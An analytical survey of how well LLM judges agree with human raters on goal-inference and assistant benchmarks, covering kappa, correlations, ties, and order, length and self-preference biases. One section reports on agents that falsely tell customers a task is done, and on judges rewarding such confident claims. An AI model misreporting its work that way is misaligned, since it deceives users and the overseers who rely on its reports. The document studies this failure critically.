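Agreement is highest and kappa is lowest on the easiest set. Almost every conversation in that set is a success, so two raters who mostly say "pass" will agree most of the time by chance. The three kappas differ so much that someone who saw only them might think they came from three different judges. Comparing kappas from benchmarks with different failure rates is therefore risky, even when researchers calculated them in the same way.

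Researchers often label kappa values, calling 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are conventions, and they don't rule out serious errors. Suppose a rater passes 90 of 100 conversations, and the judge passes those 90 and 5 of the 10 failures. Agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.64, which counts as substantial, but the judge misses half of the failures.

Publishing the four counts avoids most of this trouble, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

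### Marks with more than two levels

Many judges give marks instead of a pass or a fail. WAGIBench, for example, uses 0, 0.5 and 1. If the rater gives an inferred goal 1, plain kappa treats a judge's mark of 0.5 as no better than a 0. Weighted kappa penalizes larger misses more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}.$$

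Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the judge put at level $i$ and the rater at level $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect by chance, and $k$ is the number of levels. The weights are quadratic, which is the usual choice. On a three-level scale, a one-level disagreement has a weight of 1/4 and a two-level disagreement has a weight of 1.

The weights can make a big difference. Here are another 100 invented cases:

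| | Rater gives 0 | Rater gives 0.5 | Rater gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Judge gives 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Judge gives 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two give the same mark 60% of the time, and plain kappa is 0.39. But in all 40 disagreements their marks are one level apart, so the weighted disagreement is $0.40 \times 1/4 = 0.10$. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is $0.48 \times 1/4 + 0.18 \times 1 = 0.30$. Weighted kappa is $1 - 0.10/0.30 = 0.67$.

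Whether this leniency is sensible depends on what the levels mean. If the rater gives "ingredients for a cake" half marks because it omits Zoe's nut allergy, and the judge gives it full marks, they disagree by only one level, but the judge has made the mistake that an evaluator would most want to catch.

### Measures of order

Sometimes an evaluator mainly wants to know which of two outputs is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge and the rater put in the same order. If $J$ is the judge's score and $H$ the human one, then

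$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \operatorname{sign}(J_a - J_b) = \operatorname{sign}(H_a - H_b)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

The sign is positive, negative or zero, so this version counts a tie as correct only if both sides tie the pair. Other versions drop ties or give them partial credit, which can change the result a lot.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version, for $n$ cases with averages $\bar{J}$ and $\bar{H}$, is

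$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i-\bar{J})(H_i-\bar{H})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i-\bar{J})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-\bar{H})^2}}.$$

Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks. Both run from −1, when one set of scores falls as the other rises, to 1.

Like the pairwise comparison in WAGIBench, correlation ignores whether the scores are at the right level. If people give five carts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the judge gives them 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10, both correlations are 1, even though the judge gives an 8 to the cart that people rated 3. This doesn't affect the choice of the best cart, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether any cart is good enough to buy.

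### Agreeing about cases and agreeing about systems

An evaluator can calculate these measures on individual cases or on the average scores of whole systems, and good agreement at one level doesn't guarantee it at the other.

If the rater passes the first six of ten conversations with one assistant and the judge passes the last six, both report a success rate of 60%. Yet they give the same verdict on only two conversations.

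A judge can also agree with the rater on most conversations and still rank two assistants in the wrong order. Suppose two assistants have 100 conversations each, and the rater passes 80 of the first assistant's and 78 of the second's. The judge gives the same verdicts except that it wrongly passes 10 of the second assistant's failures, perhaps because that assistant sounds more confident. It agrees with the rater on 95% of the 200 conversations but scores the second assistant at 88% and ranks it first.

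A judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many conversations, but mistakes that favour one assistant don't. An evaluator choosing between assistants therefore needs evidence of system-level agreement from a reasonable number of systems, while one looking for conversations that went wrong needs item-level agreement.

### A correlation of 0.99 from three averages

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the GOOD paper, compares an LLM judge with people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. It reports a correlation between human and judge scores of 0.99 for the grocery shoppers and 0.85 for a simulated household robot that makes breakfast or arranges a desk.

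Each correlation is calculated from three pairs of average scores, one pair for each system: a baseline that reads the full conversation, GOOD with the tournament that ranks candidate goals, and GOOD without it. The table gives these averages as percentages, along with averages from a separate comparison of how well each conversation went.

| What people and the judge scored | Method | People | Judge |
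|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery carts | Baseline | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| | GOOD, tournament | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| | GOOD, simpler version | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Robot actions | Baseline | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| | GOOD, tournament | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| | GOOD, simpler version | 61.9 | 48.1 |
| Grocery conversations | Baseline | 68.6 | 76.9 |
| | GOOD, tournament | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| | GOOD, simpler version | 72.4 | 79.9 |
| Robot conversations | Baseline | 66.5 | 84.6 |
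| | GOOD, tournament | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| | GOOD, simpler version | 88.6 | 86.9 |

High correlations are easy to get from three points. The usual significance test asks how often unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero, and for three points the answer is

$$p = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos|r|.$$

For groceries, the unrounded correlation of 0.992 gives $p \approx 0.08$. For the robot, $p \approx 0.35$, so unrelated scores would produce a correlation this strong about a third of the time. With only three systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to pass the conventional threshold of 0.05.

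The robot averages also show how much the judge and people can disagree despite a correlation of 0.85. People put the two versions of GOOD 1.6 points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in their ratings. The judge put them 27.8 points apart on the same robot runs, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the tournament is a major improvement. The judge's standard errors are only about 2 points, so random variation in its scores doesn't explain the gap. The judge seems to have consistently penalized something in the simpler version's actions that people cared about much less.

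Ma and colleagues write that the judge's scores follow the same trends as the human ones, with smaller differences. That is true for the carts, where the judge put GOOD 5 to 8 points ahead of the baseline and people put it 10 to 12 points ahead. But for robot actions, the judge put the tournament version 47 points ahead of the baseline, while people put it 20 points ahead.

In both conversation comparisons, people and the judge ranked GOOD's two versions in opposite orders. People preferred the tournament version for groceries and the simpler one for the robot. The paper's caption nevertheless describes the human and judge rankings as the same. Three of the four differences are well within the margin of error, and the fourth, the judge's 2.2 points for the robot, is about twice its standard error, so this is weak evidence that people and the judge disagree about the two versions. Calculating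 the correlations for these conversation scores gives 0.81 for groceries and 0.84 for the robot. With three systems, a correlation above 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that people and the judge chose the same winner.

The scoring sheet may have made the robot conversations especially hard to tell apart by score. The printed example has nine items worth up to 5 points each, but the total is marked out of 50, so a perfect conversation would earn 45 points, or 90%. If the averages were calculated out of 50, both versions of GOOD were within about 3 points of that maximum, which left little room for one to score higher than the other.

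People and the judge did agree on last place, which both gave to the baseline in all four comparisons. If the judge had picked last place at random, it would have had a 1 in 81 chance of matching people every time. That figure isn't exact, because the comparisons share the same three methods and some of the same runs, but the agreement is unlikely to be luck. The study gives some support for using the judge to tell GOOD from a system that doesn't track goals, but almost none for using it to choose between versions of GOOD, which the main experiments also do.

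Those experiments also use more detailed rubrics than the human check did, so even a perfect correlation would have validated different instructions. Ma and colleagues could have learned more from the same ratings by comparing them cart by cart. Ten shoppers, three methods and three runs of each should have given them 90 carts to compare instead of three averages.

### Two rankings from the same judge

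In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) did check their judge case by case. Their benchmark has 2,620 conversations that each begin with a vague request. In one, a simulated user has heard that a big game is coming up and asks when it is. The assistant has to find out that the user means the Los Angeles Lakers' basketball games in October and look up the date. The user then makes two follow-up requests that depend on how the conversation has gone.

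An open-weight model, gpt-oss, judges each conversation on task success and dialogue quality. For task success, it assesses whether the assistant fully met each of the three requests. For dialogue quality, it scores consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability on a five-level scale, and the researchers combine these scores into a weighted average.

Gholami and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.68 for task success and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.53 for dialogue quality. The real gap in agreement between the two tasks is probably wider, because quadratic weights give partial credit for near misses, which are impossible with a yes-or-no verdict. They don't give a sample size for either figure, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

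Averaged over the nine assistants in the study, the judge passed about 62% of requests. If the annotators passed the same share, the kappa of 0.68 means that the judge and annotators agreed on about 85% of requests. That is good enough for many purposes, but the top two assistants, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, are only 1.7 points apart on task success. Whether that order is right depends on how evenly the judge's mistakes are spread between the two, which a pooled kappa doesn't measure.

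The two scores also rank the assistants very differently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.23. Both rankings come from the LLM judge, so this figure measures the difference between two rubrics rather than the judge's agreement with people.

| Assistant | Rank by dialogue quality | Rank by task success | Requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 | 8 | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 69.6% |
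| Gemma 4 31B | 3 | 3 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 4 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5 | 5 | 61.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6 | 9 | 55.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 2 | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8 | 6 | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 7 | 57.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini accounts for much of the difference between the rankings. The correlation rises from 0.23 to 0.64 when it is left out, so the exact figure of 0.23 is a poor guide to how such rankings would compare for other assistants. GPT-5.4-mini earns high marks for efficiency and consistency because it makes few tool calls and rarely contradicts what the tools return, but it also gives up fairly often. In 63 conversations, it scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for dialogue quality and met none of the three requests.

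In one of these, the user wanted to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands was cut off before Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and stopped there, scoring 0.925 for quality. Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. The judge counted all three requests as met, but the response scored only 0.6 for quality.

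Better agreement with people wouldn't settle which ranking to use. Even if the judge applied both rubrics exactly as the annotators did, GPT-5.4-mini could still come first on one and eighth on the other. Kappa measures whether the judge applies a rubric the way people do, not whether the rubric measures what the evaluator cares about. A score that an assistant can earn by giving up in an orderly way is a poor choice for evaluating goal inference.

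### Mistakes that people and the judge share

Agreement also rises when the judge and the annotator make the same mistake. In another ToolTurns conversation, a user asked what an 11 a.m. Central Time meeting on 30 September would be in Pacific Time. The tool returned 8 a.m. because it ignored daylight saving time. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 9 a.m., and the judge failed the answer for contradicting the tool. An annotator who followed the same instruction to trust the tool would probably have failed it too, and the shared error would have raised kappa.

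The judge can also make mistakes in goal tracking because it sees only the part of the conversation that belongs to the request it is assessing. In one case, an assistant repeated a cryptocurrency balance that a tool had returned during the first request. The judge saw only the second request, where a different tool had returned an empty list, and wrongly concluded that the assistant had made the figures up. The assistant may still have deserved to fail because it didn't explain the conflict between the two tools' results.

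If Zoe mentioned her allergy in her first request and asked for frosting in her second, this judge would score the frosting without any information about the allergy. It could pass a frosting made with almond extract. A human annotator who read only the same excerpt would probably pass it too.

A pooled kappa could hide this problem even if the annotators read everything, because the judge may be more accurate on opening requests than on follow-ups. One sign of this is that the judge mentions unsupported content in 7.3% of its explanations for failing grades on opening requests, compared with 16.5% on follow-ups. Some of those claims are probably right, since assistants may invent more as a conversation goes on. Gholami and colleagues say they don't know how far the missing evidence explains why all nine assistants score lower on follow-ups. Separate kappas for opening and follow-up requests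 would help, provided that the annotators saw the whole conversation.

### What happens to ties

People comparing two outputs often find them equally good, but LLM judges may rarely do so. Researchers then have to decide how to handle the ties.

In *Mem-PAL*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around synthetic users with months of phone records and past chats. Each new conversation starts with a short, vague question, and the assistant has to work out the need behind it from the user's history. The researchers compared their own memory system with a simpler assistant that sees only the recent phone records. GPT-4 Turbo judged which assistant better understood the user's requirement and which better suited their preferences. Two students made the same two judgments for 80 pairs of conversations.

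| Question | Who decided | Memory system better | Tie | Simpler assistant better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Judge | 45 | 4 | 31 |
| | People | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| Preference | Judge | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| | People | 41 | 11 | 28 |

The judge scores each pair of conversations six times, three times in each order, and the conversation with the higher average wins, even if the difference is a fraction of a point. Ties are rare because two averages of six scores are seldom exactly equal. Some of the 26 human ties may also be misleading. Huang and colleagues combined the students' answers by voting, but two voters who disagree have no majority. If a split vote counted as a tie, some of these ties show that the students disagreed, not that they thought both assistants did equally well.

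Huang and colleagues removed ties before calculating kappa, which came to 0.54 for requirements and 0.62 for preferences. For requirements, removing ties left 50 to 54 of the 80 pairs, depending on how many ties the judge and people shared. A kappa of 0.54 corresponds to agreement on about 78% of those pairs. If we count ties as a third verdict, the judge and people agreed on only about 49% to 57% of all 80 pairs, and kappa falls to between 0.2 and 0.35. Agreement also fell in the study by Zheng and colleagues when ties were counted.

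Dropping ties is defensible when the aim is to find out which assistant is better overall. Among pairs with a winner, people preferred the memory system in 57% for requirements and 59% for preferences, and the judge preferred it in 59% and 56%. These shares are close, but with only 80 pairs, any of the four leads could be due to chance. Ties matter much more to a developer who reads individual verdicts to see where one assistant went wrong, because in up to a third of the pairs the judge would name a loser where people saw no difference.

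Huang and colleagues suggest counting small differences in the judge's average scores as ties. This would probably help, but they would need to test it on new pairs, because a threshold chosen to match the human tie rate on these 80 pairs would make agreement on the same pairs look better than it is.

### The same judge on different tasks

A high kappa on one task is weak evidence that a model will agree with human raters on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, which contains 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated examples, mostly using the original instructions for human raters. GPT-4o tied for the highest average kappa on tasks with categorical ratings, but that average was only 0.28, and its results varied widely from task to task.

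| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-4o's kappa | Kappa for one person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which answer follows the instruction | 0.84 | not available |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same, with misleading examples | 0.58 | not available |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Persona Chat | Qualities of a chat reply | 0.24 | 0.88 |
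| Topical Chat | Qualities of a chat reply | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column helps distinguish a poor judge from a difficult task. On QAGS, GPT-4o did about as well as a person. On Persona Chat, people agreed closely and GPT-4o didn't, so the task was clear enough and the judge was at fault. On DICES-990, people barely agreed with one another, but GPT-4o's negative kappa means it agreed with them less often than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute some of the poor results on safety to the models' own safeguards. The human figures are slightly inflated, because each person's answer also counts towards the group answer it is compared with.

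Averages across several qualities can hide just as much. Mixtral 8x22B's kappa of 0.58 on Persona Chat is an average over two qualities, with a standard deviation of 0.59. The model was therefore an excellent judge of one quality, with a kappa of almost exactly 1, and a very poor judge of the other, with a kappa of about 0.16.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better on many of the datasets. But a stronger judge can be better at some tasks than others, as the two kappas in ToolTurns show. None of the datasets in JUDGE-BENCH tests whether a judge can tell that an assistant has understood a user's goal. Even within goal tracking, the judge used by Mehri and colleagues agreed with people much more often on profile facts than on rules of behaviour.

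Agreement also depends on who the raters are and where the text comes from. On tasks with graded scores, all the models tested in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed with people more about human-written text than about model-generated text. A judge validated against crowd workers' ratings of human conversations could therefore show higher agreement than it would against experts' ratings of goals written by an assistant.

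Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge with human ratings from the task where it will be used. For goal inference, the sample should include enough of the failures that matter most, such as missed allergies and dropped constraints, to report the judge's specificity on them separately. If only 3 of 100 validation conversations involve an allergy, a judge that gets all three wrong can still reach 97% agreement.

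## Biases of LLM judges and how they distort goal scores

A biased judge errs in one direction, so a larger sample makes the wrong score look more certain without correcting it. An assistant that benefits from the bias can win a comparison without understanding its users any better.

Researchers have measured only some of the known biases on tasks where a user has a goal and there is a record of whether the assistant met it. For the others, we have to assume that results from other tasks carry over.

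| Possible bias | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Order of presentation | General chat, summaries |
| Length | General chat, medical advice |
| Leniency towards confident or partial work | Customer-service tasks with a known goal |
| Preference for the usual goal | Mostly inference |
| Preference for the judge's own or related models | General chat, medical advice, feedback on stories |
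| Different verdicts from run to run | Customer-service tasks, general chat |
| Mistakes shared between judges | Logic questions about short texts, general chat |

### Order of presentation

An LLM judge comparing two possible goals for Zoe may favour whichever is in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. The standard test is to show the judge the same two goals in both orders and check whether it picks the same goal each time.

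Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judges, using chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than Qwen, still had a bias of 8.3 points, although the researchers had switched off its built-in reasoning.

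A judge with a small average position bias can still give many unstable verdicts, because some may favour the first answer and others the second. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers changed, and on 17% of pairs in a harder set with objectively correct answers.

The direction of a judge's order bias can also vary between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 83% of the same model's order-dependent verdicts favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 of 908 such cases there and the first in only one, yet its bias in the study by Norman and colleagues was just 4.1 points. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's order bias with the prompt and material it will use, rather than subtract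 a published figure.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes either position's advantage but can discard a lot of information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts from a panel of older open-weight models reversed when the order was swapped. Indecision alone can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ whatever the order, two independent verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%.

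If a share $r$ of verdicts reverse and the better assistant wins a share $w$ of the others, its reported win rate, counting ties as half a win, is

$$\frac{r}{2} + (1-r)w.$$

With $w = 0.70$, the win rate is 59% when $r = 0.554$ and 68% when $r = 0.09$. A judge with a strong order bias can therefore make a clear difference between assistants look small, even after the remedy.

None of these studies compared inferred goals, but order bias probably affects those comparisons too. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order matters most when two answers are close in quality. Many important goal comparisons are this close, such as "lemon drizzle cake" against "lemon drizzle cake, no nuts". The tournament in GOOD would be vulnerable to order bias unless it ran each comparison in both orders.

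Scoring one answer at a time doesn't entirely remove order bias, because the judge still reads a list of possible marks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a remedy that rotates the list so each mark appears equally often in each position, and combines the results. This takes 2n readings on an n-point scale, so WAGIBench's three marks would need six readings per goal.

### Length and restatement

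A longer answer has more chances to include something the judge will credit. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average. In 200 simulated consultations, the gain was between 1.7 and 3.0 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

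These comparisons control for the question, the judge, the author and the position. But nobody lengthened the answers artificially, so longer answers may have scored higher because they were more complete, which was one of the five scoring criteria. The doctors had not finished checking the rankings, so we don't know how much of the gain was deserved. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that better separates the effect of length from that of completeness. Long medical answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

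Other studies found much less length bias. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Norman and colleagues report a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They suggest that length bias has become a minor concern under ordinary pairwise rubrics, but I would not rely on that correlation figure.

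With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, so 21 values this close to zero may be due more to how the correlations were calculated than to the judges' behavior.

Length could distort a goal score when assistants describe goals in their own style. A judge may rate "Ingredients for a light lemon drizzle cake that will suit guests on Sunday" as showing better understanding than "lemon drizzle, no nuts", although the longer description omits the nut allergy. Giving every assistant the same short format for its goals would limit this without penalizing relevant detail.

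Judges may also give an assistant too much credit for restating the request. Suppose an assistant tells Zoe, "So you'd like a light lemon cake with no nuts." This is useful, because she can correct it, but it doesn't show that the assistant will act on the information. The bias is an inference, which an evaluator could test by adding the sentence to a transcript while leaving the goal list and the cart unchanged. Any rise in the score for the cart would be bias.

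### Leniency towards work that sounds finished

The closest evidence on restatement comes from goal tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that tell a customer a job is done when the database shows it isn't. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, these "false successes" made up 36% of 1,730 failures. Another 44% were honest failures, in which the agent admitted it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person. The rest were unclear.

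Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a sample of 295 conversations and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge did well under any of the prompts. The best result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, Sonnet scored 0.58, and giving it the full task specification raised that to 0.63.

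The judges also gave honest failures a higher likelihood of failure than false successes, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups had failed, so an accurate judge would have rated them about equally. Some of the gap may be justified, because an agent that claims success may have completed more of the steps. But in a preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style without altering the work, and this changed roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts.

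This bias helps some assistants much more than others. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. If two assistants with these proportions both succeeded on 70% of tasks, and the judge passed half of the false successes and no other failures, the first would score 72% and the second 82%.

Judges can also be lenient when an agent has tried hard. *MM-tau-p2* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested customer-service agents by text and voice, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges. GPT-5 passed most conversations in which the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person, reasoning that the agent had tried everything it could. This was sometimes right, but GPT-5 also passed agents that should have solved the problem. Its pass rates were up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's.

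The best remedy is to hide the assistant's claims from the judge and score what it did. One of Ma and colleagues' cart judges worked this way, but their penalty for showing no goal reasoning rewards a system for what it writes.

Comparing an agent's actions with a fixed list avoids persuasion but works badly when goals change. In one of Purwar and Choudhary's retail tasks, the user is meant to ask about exchanging two products, then decide at the last minute to exchange only one. In one run, the simulated user changed its mind early, so the agent never looked up the other product. The fixed check failed the agent for skipping a step that was no longer needed. Purwar and Choudhary propose giving a judge both the expected and the actual actions and letting it decide which were necessary. This restores some of the judge's discretion but bases it on a record of what happened.

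### The goal most people would have

Suppose Zoe is teaching a class on baking mistakes and asks for the ingredients for a lemon cake that won't rise. One assistant leaves out the baking powder, as she wanted. Another buys the ingredients for an ordinary lemon cake. An LLM judge biased toward ordinary recipes might score the second assistant higher, or treat the missing baking powder as an oversight.

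A judge can reasonably rely somewhat on what people usually want. If 1 baker in 200 wants a flat cake, and Zoe's words are 50 times as likely to come from such a baker as from any other, Bayes' rule gives only a 20% chance that she wants one. If her words are 5,000 times as likely, the chance is 96%. A judge that still rejects a flat cake as her goal is giving too little weight to what she said.

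Several findings suggest that LLM judges do this with unusual goals, though none shows it directly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists "unfamiliar success state" among the reasons judges mark successful phone agents as having failed. In these cases, the judge applied stricter criteria than the benchmark did. In the study by Baan and colleagues, the judge's one known mistake was to accept an answer to the more obvious reading of a question. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text they find easier to predict, and a common goal is probably easier to predict than a rare one.

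People may share this bias, since the human raters all chose drawing tutorials for the vase recording in WAGIBench. If so, agreement between the judge and human raters is poor evidence that the judge handles unusual goals well.

A direct test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user states a common goal or a rare one. The judge would score a correct and an incorrect inference for each conversation. It would be biased toward common goals if it passed fewer correct inferences when the goal was rare, or more incorrect ones when they matched the usual goal. Giving the judge a reference goal or asking it to quote the user's words before scoring should help, but the studies discussed here haven't tested either remedy on this problem.

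### Preference for its own output

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. For an answer written by model $j$, they calculated

$$\text{bias}_j = (\text{average rank from the other seven judges}) - (\text{rank from judge } j).$$

A positive number means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other models did. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

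| Judge | Places gained by its own answer | Head-to-head wins it gave itself | Extra marks it gave itself (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Win rates alone would be misleading. Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the panel as a whole also ranked it first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely beat its competitors even in its own rankings, yet it placed itself higher than the other judges did. Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, which can happen when a judge marks all answers strictly.

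The measured bias of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer, because the other judges push that answer down when they promote their own. If every judge moved its own answer up by $b$ places and the rest down evenly, the measured bias would be $8b/7$, so $b$ would be about 1.07.

The bias appeared even though the authors' names were hidden, so hiding them doesn't solve the problem. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric also made almost no difference. In the simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

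A judge may favour its own answers because it writes and scores by the same standard. A model with a preference for cautious advice will probably both write it and score it highly. Without the doctors' ratings, we can't tell whether the model's standard was better than that of the other seven judges.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar preference for related models, even though no model judged its own answers. The table shows the share of support each family's answers received, with a tie counting as half.

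| Family | From its own family's judge | Average from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

A simpler calculation compares how a judge rates its own family's answers with how it rates other families' answers. It made Qwen look very biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4 points), because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. With the answers held fixed, both had a bias of 7.6 points. Controlling for human raters' preferences didn't reduce this bias. Controlling for how predictable each text was to the judge reduced it by 61%, so familiarity probably explains much of the bias.

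Not every study finds that LLM judges favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, shows no strong pattern among frontier judges.

Self-preference probably distorts goal scores less than scores for medical advice, because a short goal leaves less room for style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports this. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark, but bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Judges that look at images can also favor their own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference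 Bias* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro did so relatively strongly and GPT-4o weakly.

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. Self-preference matters less when every system compared uses the same model, as in the AURA study, because it should raise all their scores.

### Different verdicts on the same kind of case

Purwar and Choudhary found that a judge can give inconsistent verdicts even with detailed instructions. In their telecom tasks, a customer's phone sometimes has no service because the SIM card is locked. The agent can't unlock it, so it should find the cause and transfer the customer to a person. On similar conversations with identical prompts, the judges sometimes marked this outcome as a success and sometimes as a failure.

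The original prompt allowed transfers only when they were absolutely necessary. Purwar and Choudhary revised it to name locked SIM cards as a valid reason. This resolved two of the cases, but three others still got split verdicts.

The revised wording may have contributed to this. A task counts as resolved when the agent provides "a satisfactory resolution" and transfers the customer only if the SIM is locked. This permits the transfer but doesn't define it as a resolution. In one case, the judge also counted unlocking the SIM as a second task in only one of two runs, so the runs differed on how many goals the customer had. The same uncertainty about what counts as resolved could arise if the shop had no nut-free flour and Zoe's assistant told her so. A rubric would need to specify whether that is a success, a failure or neither.

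These inconsistencies make the scores least reliable on hard tasks, which are more likely to end in a transfer. But the researchers give only a handful of examples and no overall rate of contradictory verdicts.

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but can hide an unclear rule. If a judge passes a certain kind of case 60% of the time, the majority of five independent runs will pass it 68% of the time. With enough runs, it would nearly always pass, and the scores would look stable even though nobody had decided whether the case should pass. Collecting the cases where runs disagree and rewriting the rubric is more useful.

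Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias of their 21 judges and made the same mistake nearly every time, with a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1.

### Why judges disagree with one another

Judges can disagree because they assess an answer's attributes differently or because they give those attributes different weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs, mostly from general chat, and identify which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy.

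Two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time but agreed on attributes, such as which response was more specific, 88.2% of the time. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, although all 19 found one plan more specific and all 18 with a consistent view found the other more insightful.

To estimate how much each attribute mattered to a judge, Cao and colleagues fitted

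$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w_1d_1 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87}),$$

where each $d$ records which answer has more of an attribute, each $w$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ allows for a general lean towards A or B, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

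Seven human raters also agreed less on winners (62.1%) than on attributes (92.3%) across 23 selected cases. The researchers chose most of these cases because models disagreed about them, so the results show that people can disagree in this way but not how often they do.

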